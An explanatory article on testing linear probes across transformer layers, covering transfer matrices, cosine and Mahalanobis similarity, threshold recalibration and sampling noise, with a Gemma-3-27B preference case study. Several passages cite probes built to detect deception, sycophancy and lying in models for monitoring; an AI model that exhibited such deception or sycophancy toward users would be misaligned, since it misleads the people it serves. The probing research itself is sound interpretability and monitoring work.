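# Cross-layer transfer of linear probes and the rotation of concept directions in transformers

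## What does it mean to train a probe at one layer and test it at another?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a neural network's internal activity. In a language model, the label might be whether a statement is true or whether a film review is positive. Researchers usually train and use the probe at the same layer. To test cross-layer transfer, they apply the trained probe at a different layer without changing its weights. If it still works, the two layers represent the concept in a similar form. If it fails, either the concept is missing at the new layer or its form has changed, and much of the work in this area tries to distinguish those two cases.

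### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it.

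Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Write x(0) for the token's starting vector and c(l) for whatever layer l adds. Then

x(l) = x(l−1) + c(l) = x(0) + c(1) + … + c(l).

"The activation at layer l" means x(l), the value after layer l has made its addition. Every x(l) has the same number of entries, called the model's width. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model often used in this literature, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A probe trained at layer 10 therefore has 4,096 weights, and their dot product with an activation at layer 20 can be computed.

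Because each layer adds to a running sum, there is also some reason to expect a probe's result at another layer to be meaningful. Whatever layer 10 added is still in the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw signs that some components do this, removing what earlier layers had added. More recently, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the additions of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, most clearly in the first two-thirds of the network. So what a layer adds tends to persist, but not reliably. Later layers may also add the same concept again along a new direction, which changes the best direction for a probe even if nothing has erased the old one.

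### Linear probes and concept directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a convenient example. They assembled lists of simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", ran them through models of the LLaMA-2 family, and recorded the activation above the punctuation mark that ends each statement. Every statement thus yields one vector x and one label. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries,

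score(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and predicts "true" when the score exceeds a threshold t. Here d is the width, and the probe consists of nothing but w and t. Geometrically, w picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Scaled to length 1, w serves as the concept direction at that layer.

There are two common ways to get w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

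p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x − t)),

and adjusts w and t until the probabilities match the training labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The alternative needs no optimisation. It takes the mean activation μ⁺ over the true statements and the mean μ⁻ over the false ones, and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

This is the difference-in-means direction, which some papers call the mass-mean direction.

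Difference of means and logistic regression can give noticeably different directions on the same data, for a reason Marks and Tegmark explain. Suppose, in two dimensions, that truth shifts activations along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature varies widely along (0.6, 0.8). The unrelated feature averages out within each class, so the difference of means is (1, 0). If the classes are perfectly separable, logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest gap between them. Here that boundary corresponds to the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8) and so removes the unrelated feature's effect. This direction is 37 degrees away from (1, 0). An angle of that size between probes at two layers would look like a substantial rotation, but here it appears within a single layer. Comparisons across layers therefore make sense only if the same method is used at every layer.

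Neither method can be assumed to find the concept's one true direction. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used logistic regression and difference-in-means to fit directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each direction for detection and for steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by adding the direction to the residual stream. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better at detection and difference-in-means was better at steering. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the order was reversed.

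### Scoring a probe at a layer it was not made for

A probe's native accuracy is its accuracy on held-out examples at the layer where it was trained. At other layers, accuracy can be misleading because the probe's threshold may no longer suit the scores. For example, a probe with threshold 2 might give scores of 3 and 4 to two true statements and 0 and 1 to two false ones. If every score is five points higher at a later layer, the true statements get 8 and 9 and the false ones 5 and 6. The probe then labels everything "true" and its accuracy drops to chance (50%), even though it still scores both true statements above both false ones. Shifts like this are to be expected in practice because the overall size of activations changes with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) confirmed that their average length grows from layer to layer.

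For this reason, many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random, and a value clearly below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is 1 at both layers in the example above.

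Equal width is not enough for a probe to transfer between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B come from different companies, but both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe from one runs on the other without any adjustment. On a set of trivia tasks, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.97 for probes that stay in their own model and 0.48, no better than guessing, for probes moved between the two. The moved probes fail because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, and every weight matrix along with it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates. Layers of a single model are more likely to share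 them, because they all add to the same vector.

### The transfer matrix

To study transfer systematically, researchers fit one probe at every layer and test each of them at every layer. The scores form a square table, the transfer matrix. Here is an invented example with four layers of a model, where each cell holds an AUROC:

| Training layer ↓ / test layer → | 4 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
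| **4** | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| **12** | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| **20** | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| **28** | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the native scores. They rise with depth from 0.70 and level off at about 0.95, so the label is easier to read in later layers. Each row shows one probe's scores across the layers. The layer-12 probe drops from 0.90 at its own layer to 0.84 at layer 20 and 0.80 at layer 28. Cells above the diagonal are for probes tested at a later layer than the one they were trained on, and cells below it are for probes tested at an earlier one. Swapping the probes of layers 20 and 28 barely lowers their scores. In a larger matrix, a run of layers with interchangeable probes appears as a bright square, or block.

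A transfer score should be compared with the native scores in both its row and its column, where a native score is that of a probe trained and tested at the same layer. The layer-12 probe scores 0.90 at its own layer and 0.66 at layer 4. But the probe trained at layer 4 scores only 0.70 there, so most of the drop comes from the label being harder to decode at layer 4, and little from a mismatch of directions. The transfer loss is much larger for the layer-4 probe, which scores 0.61 at layer 12, where the native probe scores 0.90.

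Published matrices differ in layout. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) puts training layers in rows and test layers in columns, as above, but each cell holds a correlation instead of an AUROC because the label is a number. Other papers swap the axes, so a reader who doesn't check them can mistake forward transfer for backward transfer.

### Cosine similarity and its random floor

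The second common measure ignores the examples and compares the directions themselves. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In between, 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees and 0.5 to 60 degrees. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give the usual justification for comparing directions from different depths in this way, namely that the additive stream puts them all in one shared space. Unlike the transfer matrix, a table of cosines is always symmetric. The measures can also disagree outright, since a direction that overlaps only partly with a layer's own may still rank the examples well.

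The cosine between two directions can be judged against the cosine expected by chance. In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so their cosine is close to 0. If the space is rotated so that one of them lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the other, written as a vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.016 at width 4,096 and 0.020 at width 2,560.

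This random baseline is very low, so two directions can exceed it without being closely aligned. At width 4,096, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above zero and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, which is close to perpendicular.

The formula also assumes that directions spread evenly over all the dimensions, which may not be true of real activations. Patrawala and colleagues allowed for this when they judged how unusual it is for one layer's addition to oppose the previous layer's. By the formula, a cosine below −0.1 at width 4,096 is at least six standard deviations from zero. When they instead compared against vectors drawn independently from each layer's actual outputs, a typical case of opposition was only about three standard deviations out. They studied the additions of whole layers, not concept directions, but the same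 caution seems wise for both.

### Where the method comes from

Probes in this form go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate probe at each of a series of layers in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what a picture shows. The error fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last of these layers. A layer cannot add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked, so the falling error means the information became easier for a linear classifier to use.

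Alain and Bengio asked whether successive layers refine one representation or replace it with another. Their experiment could not settle this, because each layer's probe had its own weights, and good scores at every layer are just as compatible with one stable representation as with a new one at each layer. They never tested a probe at a layer other than the one it was trained on. They could not have done so directly over the whole depth of ResNet-50, because the number of channels (the entries that a probe takes as input) grows from 256 to 2,048.

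Neuroscientists had already faced the same problem across time rather than across layers. In *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, King and Dehaene (2014) considered classifiers that predict, moment by moment, what a person has just seen or heard from recordings of brain activity. They proposed training a classifier at one moment t, testing it at every other moment t′, and arranging the scores in a matrix. Others had occasionally done this, but King and Dehaene made it a general method and used simulations to work out what different patterns in the matrix mean.

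In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that either matched or differed. Classifiers could detect the odd sound from roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds after it began, but each worked only near its own training time. The matrix therefore showed a narrow band along the diagonal, which indicates a sequence of different activity patterns. For a later brain response to rare melodies, the matrix showed a filled square, which suggests a single lasting pattern. Testing each classifier only at its own training time, which gives the diagonal scores, would not have revealed this difference.

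Two of King and Dehaene's observations also apply to layers. First, scores off the diagonal sometimes fall below chance. For example, a classifier for an image's position, trained when the image appears, gets the answer backwards when the image vanishes, because the pattern returns with its sign flipped. Second, an asymmetric matrix need not reflect a change of code. In their simulations, a classifier trained on a strong signal and tested on a weak one did better than the reverse, and the invented table above has the same asymmetry between layers 4 and 12. They also recommended a threshold-free score over accuracy, since a classifier tested away from its training time may put every trial in one class.

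Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, brought the matrix to language models. They studied an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes. The label was whether the subject was singular or plural, which the network must retain until it reaches the verb. They trained a classifier at each step from subject to verb and tested it at all the others. When the network got the verb right, the classifiers from the steps in between worked on one another's data with little loss of accuracy, while those from the subject and the verb transferred poorly. They concluded that the network used at least two codes, a short-lived one around the subject and a more durable one after it.

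They then held the time step fixed, trained a classifier on each of ten components of the network (five in each of its two layers), and tested it on the others. The resulting "spatial generalization matrix" is a close forerunner of the layer-by-layer matrix, though with only two layers it could show little about the effect of depth. An LSTM of this kind also lacks the running sum that ties the coordinates of one layer to those of the next in a transformer.

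Plots by Marks and Tegmark already showed that a transformer's concept directions turn between layers, even though the layers share one residual stream. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and the negated versions of the same statements separated along the opposite one. The two directions were at right angles further up and lined up in later layers, so at least one of them must have turned. Plots like these leave open how fast a probe's score falls as the test layer moves away from the training layer, how far the concept's direction turns between adjacent layers and over the whole network, and whether it turns a little at every layer or stays fixed for long stretches and then jumps.

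## Why can a probe transfer well when the two directions look different?

A probe can rank examples at a later layer almost perfectly even when its weights are nearly orthogonal to those of the probe trained on that layer. This is possible because a probe's scores depend on both its weights and the activations, while ordinary cosine similarity compares only the weights.

### Comparing scores instead of weights

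Take two probes with weight vectors u and v, and apply both to the same activations. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of those activations: its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The scores u·x then have variance uᵀΣu, the scores v·x have variance vᵀΣv, and the covariance between the two sets of scores is uᵀΣv. Their correlation is therefore

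corr(u·x, v·x) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)).

The right-hand side is a cosine with Σ inserted into every inner product. It is usually called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, or the weighted cosine for short. It would equal the ordinary cosine if all coordinates had the same variance and were uncorrelated.

The two can differ enormously. Let the weights be (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, an angle of 143 degrees, so the directions look almost opposed. Now suppose that the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.001. The weighted cosine is

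(1 − 9 × 0.001) / (1 + 9 × 0.001) = 0.991 / 1.009 ≈ 0.98.

The second coordinate hardly varies, so the weights 3 and −3 have little effect, and the two probes give nearly the same scores. Two probes can also give very different scores even when their ordinary cosine is high. For example, the weights (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8, but if the coordinates have variances of 0.001 and 1, their weighted cosine is −0.98.

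Real activations are similarly lopsided. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated that their data from a model of width 8,192 effectively varied along fewer than 100 dimensions. The other dimensions barely affect any score, but they all count in the ordinary cosine.

They fitted logistic-regression probes on statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on several kinds of lying, then tested each probe on the other datasets. The weighted cosine between a transferred probe and one trained on the target dataset explained 98% of the variation in the transferred probe's AUROC in a linear fit (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A probe for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical statements, while a probe for sycophantic lying scored only 0.60 on definitional ones. Yet the ordinary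 cosine was close to zero for most pairs of domains, whether the probes transferred well or badly.

This test measured transfer between domains at a single layer, layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, not transfer between layers. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated it at layers 20, 50 and 65 and found an R² of at least 0.96 each time, but they also tested every probe at the layer it was trained on. At layer 33, they found an R² of 0.44 for the ordinary cosine, lower than the original 0.56. On a mixed set of language benchmarks, it fell to 0.06, while the R² for the weighted cosine was still 0.94.

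Their main contribution is a proof of why the relationship is so nearly straight. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, then AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are also balanced and easy to separate, and the native probe is close to the best possible one, the weighted cosine is approximately s/√(4 + s²). Some values:

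| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities flatten out as s grows, and at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

The proof doesn't depend on where the transferred probe comes from, so it should also hold for a probe from another layer, as long as the covariance matrix and the native probe both come from the test layer. A table of weighted cosines would then be asymmetric, like a transfer matrix and unlike a table of ordinary cosines. This is an extrapolation from the algebra that neither paper tested.

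The assumptions matter. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83 when Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte replaced the total covariance with the within-class covariance, and to 0.79 when they used a difference-in-means direction as the native probe. The scores of two probes can correlate within each class for reasons unrelated to the label, and a difference-in-means direction does not remove this shared variation. The measure also requires labelled data at the test layer, so it helps explain a transfer matrix but doesn't remove the need to compute one.

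### Why regression weights and class means disagree

In the earlier example, logistic regression turned 37 degrees away from the difference of means to avoid an unrelated feature, but the angle can be much larger. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation equals the label plus independent noise, and the second equals half of that noise. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference-in-means direction is (1, 0). But the weights (1, −2) cancel the noise and recover the label exactly. The cosine between the two directions is 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees. If the second coordinate held only a tenth of the noise, the best weight on it would be −10 and the angle would grow to 84 degrees. It is therefore normal for a good classifier to put large weights on coordinates that hardly vary.

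In general, if both classes have the same covariance matrix S, the best linear weights are

w = S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

which is linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark arrive at this direction when they correct their difference of means for covariance. Multiplying w by the covariance matrix undoes the inverse and gives back the direction of the class-mean difference. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows two terms from brain imaging for the pair. The weights are a filter, the direction from which one can best read the concept. The class-mean difference is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

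A probe's filter (its weights) can point in a very different direction from its pattern (the weights multiplied by the covariance matrix). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 logistic-regression probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when the researchers insert it into a run without such reasoning. The median cosine between filter and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the class-mean difference was 0.99, as expected from the algebra.

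The same algebra explains how a probe can transfer at a large angle. Since uᵀΣv is the ordinary dot product of u with Σv, the weighted cosine compares the transferred probe's weights with the native probe's pattern, not its weights. Transfer depends on how far the transferred weights separate the two classes' average scores at the test layer, relative to the spread of scores within each class. For example, if the class means are 10 units apart at that layer and a transferred weight vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.2 with the line between them (an angle of 78 degrees), the average scores differ by 2. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, s is 2 and the AUROC is 0.92.

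The angle between regression weights and the class-mean difference also depends on how one fits the regression. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the two directions at all 28 layers of the small model Qwen3-0.6B, for the distinction between reasoning problems and factual questions. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.85. It was highest in the first layers and lowest, at about 0.75, near layer 15, although both directions separated the classes almost perfectly there. Two studies of the same model could therefore find different amounts of rotation if one used regression weights and the other used class means.

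The strength of the penalty on large weights affects the gap. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) points out that strengthening this penalty moves logistic-regression weights towards the class-mean difference when the data is balanced and centred. So if cross-validation picks a different penalty at every layer, part of an apparent rotation may come from the penalty. The same study moved probes between models and found that the penalty that gave the best native accuracy was too weak for transfer. The class-mean difference retained the most performance on all four core tasks.

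Regression weights also vary more between training samples than the class-mean difference does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between a probe's two least similar versions was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the regression weights, compared with 0.99 for the class-mean difference. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training data, so versions fitted on entirely separate samples would probably be less similar.

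### Why the sign matters

Some studies report the absolute value of the cosine, which turns −0.9 into 0.9. This is reasonable for methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without labels, because the sign of the result is arbitrary. But a labelled concept direction points from negative to positive examples, so reversing it reverses every prediction and turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

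*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives a simple example in which a difference-in-means probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes and is then applied to blue ones. The gap between the average scores of blue squares and blue circles is proportional to the signed cosine between the square-circle directions for red and blue shapes. The two averages are equal when the cosine is 0 and in the wrong order when it is negative.

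*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a similar case. The prompts in one dataset instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements went against instructions and were labeled as lies. A probe fitted on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance, but would score 0.72 if multiplied by −1. Absolute cosine is the same for both versions of the probe, and confusing them would be a serious error in a monitoring system.

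Absolute values raise the random floor as well: between random directions they average about 0.8/√d, or 0.012 at width 4,096, instead of zero.

Even the sign of an ordinary cosine between two regression weight vectors can mislead. The weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) had an ordinary cosine of −0.8 but produced nearly identical scores. The cosine between a probe's weights and the test layer's class-mean difference is safer, because a positive value means that the positive examples score higher on average.

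### A good direction with a bad threshold

A probe can also fail when its direction still separates the classes. An offset shared by every activation can reduce accuracy to chance without changing the AUROC, as in the earlier example where every score rose by five points.

A change of scale does less damage. Suppose that at the training layer the negative examples score 0 on average and the positive ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A threshold of 1 then classifies 84% of a balanced set correctly. If all activations grow eightfold, the averages become 0 and 16 and the standard deviation becomes 8. Accuracy at the old threshold falls to 76%, again with no change in AUROC. Growth of that size is realistic, since *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) found that the typical size of an activation's entries in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, rose from about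 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late ones.

The simplest procedure is to copy the threshold along with the weights. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) did this for probes that detect whether a model is complying with a request, moving them between 20 subject domains. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.903 to 0.880, but in the worst cases it was 0.556, close to chance. A threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate in one domain gave a rate of 26 to 31% in the worst 5% of transfers.

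Refitting the threshold often takes very few labelled examples, since it means estimating one number. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used probes on video-language models to predict whether the part of a video shown so far was enough to answer a question. On test sets where far fewer cases were positive than in training, accuracy was 23 percentage points lower with a copied threshold than with the best possible one. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap. But only 13 to 29% of the cases were positive, and even the best possible threshold was less than three points more accurate than always answering "not ready". The probes' AUROC of 0.65 to 0.76 is a better measure of how well they separated the two kinds of case.

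Standardising, which needs no labels, means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation at each layer before applying the probe. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used this to improve the accuracy of a probe for three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B. The probe was trained on prompts that gave the model a persona and tested on scenarios without one. The persona instruction had shifted all the activations by the same offset, so at layer 22 the probe got 45% right without standardising, compared with 33% for guessing. Standardising each set with its own statistics raised this to 82%. A new probe fitted on the persona-free scenarios reached 100%, and some of the remaining difference may be a real change of direction, since subtracting a mean cannot correct a rotation.

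Standardising every coordinate repairs the threshold, but it can also change the probe's direction in the residual stream. A weight w_j on a standardised coordinate equals a weight w_j/σ_j on the original one, where σ_j is that coordinate's standard deviation. If one coordinate's standard deviation grows tenfold between two layers while the others stay the same, its effective weight shrinks tenfold, which changes the probe's direction and can raise or lower its AUROC. Standardising only the final scores leaves both the direction and the AUROC unchanged.

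| Procedure | Needed at the test layer | Corrects an offset? | Can change AUROC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the threshold | Nothing | No | No |
| Refit the threshold | A few labelled examples | Yes | No |
| Standardise the scores | Unlabelled examples | Yes, if the class mix is unchanged | No |
| Standardise every coordinate | Unlabelled examples | Yes, if the class mix is unchanged | Yes |

The condition on class mix is needed because a set with more positives has a different mean even if nothing else has changed. Studies across layers usually meet this condition because they run the same examples through every layer. The three transfer studies above moved probes between domains or prompts, so their results illustrate how the procedures behave but don't measure how large the shifts between layers are.

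Changing the threshold cannot fix a probe that no longer ranks positive cases above negative ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) transferred probes for unsafe requests between two image-and-text benchmarks. The threshold copied from the source benchmark was meant to allow 5% false alarms but allowed up to 79.5%. Recalibrating it brought the rate back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6 to 14% of the unsafe cases on average, and even a threshold chosen with the test labels caught no more than 15%. Their AUROC was 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes fitted on the target benchmark. Low accuracy can come from a misplaced threshold or a poor ranking, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell them apart.

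### How estimation error lowers a cosine

Researchers never have the concept direction itself, only an estimate from a finite number of examples. Write the estimated class-mean difference as c + e, where c is the value that unlimited data would give and e is the sampling error. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the errors of two independent estimates are usually close to perpendicular to each other and to c. The dot product of the two estimates is then about |c|², while each has a squared length of about |c|² + |e|². Their cosine is therefore about

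r = |c|² / (|c|² + |e|²) = 1 / (1 + q), where q = |e|²/|c|².

Two estimates of exactly the same direction thus have a cosine below 1, and how far below depends on the amount of data. To find out, one can split the examples at a layer into two halves and compare the directions they give. That cosine, the split-half reliability, applies to estimates from half the data. Doubling the data halves q, so two independent estimates that each used the full amount would have a cosine of

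R = 1 / (1 + q/2) = 2r / (1 + r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to correlations in the same way. If the split-half cosine is 0.70, q is 0.43 and R is 1.40/1.70, or about 0.82. If each layer's estimate came from its own full-sized set of texts, a direction that had not moved would then appear to turn 35 degrees between the two layers.

The formula can be checked against *From Stories to Features* (2026), which describes directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as optimism and pessimism, in three models. With 250 stories for each side of a pair, independent estimates of the same direction had median cosines of 0.988 to 0.990, depending on the model. The formula predicts 0.994 to 0.995 for twice as many stories, which matches the study's results.

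Two different language models had written the stories, and directions fitted on one writer's stories had cosines of about 0.87 with those fitted on the other's. Sampling noise was too small to explain this difference. The directions still classified the other writer's stories with an AUROC above 0.99, so the change of angle barely reduced transfer.

Smaller samples give much noisier directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a reference direction from 500 pairs, for most of 36 datasets. The 100 pairs were part of the 500, which makes the agreement higher than it would be between separate samples. Good classification also doesn't show that a direction is precise. In *From Stories to Features*, AUROC improved with fewer stories than the directions needed to stabilize.

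When two layers have different reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the expected cosine between independent estimates is

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R₁R₂).

If both reliabilities are 0.82, an observed cosine of 0.60 suggests a true cosine of about 0.73. It is also useful to compare the observed cosine directly with the split-half value. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compared the cosine between two of its directions with the cosine between half-sample estimates of a single direction, rather than with 1.

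### When both layers use the same texts

The formula assumes independent errors, but most studies across layers violate this assumption because they run the same texts through the whole model. If too many of the positive texts happen to be about football, the estimates at layers 10 and 11 both tilt towards football, because the residual stream passes most of its contents from one layer to the next.

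Let k be the cosine between the errors at the two layers, and let q now stand for the noise ratio of the full sample, equal at both. The expected cosine becomes

(true cosine + qk) / (1 + q).

In the example above, q for the full sample is 0.21. If the concept has not moved and k is 0.9, the estimated cosine is 0.98, far above the supposed cap of 0.82. If the true cosine is 0.60, the estimate would be about 0.49 with separate texts and 0.65 with shared texts. Shared noise can therefore cancel the usual loss and also hide a rotation. In the extreme case where labels are assigned at random and there is no concept, the cosine would equal k, and a table of values near 0.9 would look like evidence of a stable direction.

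Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured the figure of 0.70 for mathematical concepts in the middle layers and warned that such noise limits any single concept's cosine. But the study used the same texts at every layer, and its cosines between adjacent layers were 0.88 to 0.90, above the limit of 0.82 for independent estimates.

The remedy is to estimate the direction at one layer from half of the texts and the direction at the other layer from the other half, so that their errors are independent. Dividing the cosine between these two estimates by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the split-half cosines at the two layers, then corrects for the noise. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.70 and the cosine across halves is 0.42, the corrected value is 0.60. The correction is unstable when r₁ and r₂ are low, because it also magnifies any error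 in the measured cosine, by a factor of five when both are 0.20.

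## How quickly does a probe's accuracy fall as the layers grow further apart?

The rate of decline varies across published transfer matrices. In some, accuracy falls a little with each extra layer between the training and test layers. In the most detailed recent case, probes kept working across thirty layers in the later part of the model but transferred poorly between its early and late layers, although those two groups are only twelve layers apart at their closest.

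### Preferences in Gemma-3-27B

That case comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, which used Google's Gemma-3-27B, a model with 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The probes were trained to predict how strongly the model favours a task. To measure this, the researchers showed the model two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to carry out. From these choices, they fitted a number for each task, called its utility, so that the model tended to choose the task with the higher utility. The 6,000 tasks included real chat requests, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers fitted each probe on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights, and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

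Utilities are numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, so each probe is a linear regression, scored by the correlation r between predicted and measured utilities. Like AUROC, r does not depend on a threshold.

The researchers fitted probes at 20 layers from layer 2 to layer 59, about one layer in three, using the activation at the token that closes the user's message. Native r was about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, peaking at 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly. With 1,000 test tasks, the standard error of r is about 0.02 near 0.6 and 0.01 near 0.8, so the rise is real but the peak's exact position is uncertain. At the next token, r peaked at 0.835 at layer 29.

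Comparing probes from different layers, the researchers found two groups, one early and one late:

| Pair of layers | Cosine between the probes' weights | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring probed layers within 29–59 | 0.8 or more | Close to native |
| Any two layers within 29–59 | 0.5 or more | Close to native |
| One layer from 2–17 and one from 29–59 | Near 0 | Poor in both directions |

Probes start to transfer well at about layer 26, slightly before the late group begins. A probe trained there still works at layer 59, so the distance between layers doesn't reliably predict on its own how much accuracy a probe will lose.

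The researchers conclude that the preference direction is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. This is a fair description of prediction, since the probes from layers 26 to 59, just over half of the model, are interchangeable. The geometric evidence for it is weaker, because a cosine of 0.5 means the directions are 60 degrees apart, and sampling noise from the shared training tasks may have raised even that figure. The noise could be considerable because 4,000 tasks are too few to determine 5,376 weights without the penalty.

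The near-zero cosines between the early and late groups were not enough to predict poor transfer. The same study also fitted a separate probe for the default assistant and for each of several characters the model was asked to play, such as a mathematician or a slacker. At layer 32, the weights of these seven probes had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another, yet a probe for one character predicted another character's utilities with an average r of about 0.44. Transfer between the early and late layers was in fact poor, but only the transfer matrix could establish this.

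The reason for the poor transfer is less clear. The model may represent its preferences along a different direction in the late layers, or early and late probes may pick up different information that happens to predict the same label. Gemma tends to favour some topics over others, so a probe could predict utilities fairly well just by detecting that a request is mathematical or harmful.

In an experiment at layer 32, researchers removed the probe's direction from all activations, fitted a new probe on what was left, and repeated the procedure. The new probes predicted almost as well as the original on held-out tasks from the usual mix of topics, but predictions on topics absent from the training data became much less accurate after the first removal. So even a single layer contains several perpendicular directions that predict utility, and most of them work only for topics in the training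 data.

If the layer-2 probe depends mainly on topic, its failure at layer 40 would show that the early code for topic can no longer be read along that direction, but would be little evidence about preference itself. Recomputing the transfer matrix, leaving one topic out of training at a time, would help decide between these interpretations. The researchers ran this kind of test within layers but not across them.

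### Next-token predictions in Pythia 12B

An older form of cross-layer transfer uses the model's own output step. A transformer's unembedding matrix holds one weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot products of these vectors with the normalised final activation give the scores for the next token. The matrix is in effect a large set of linear probes for the last layer. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this output step to the activations of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. This amounts to testing these probes at every earlier layer.

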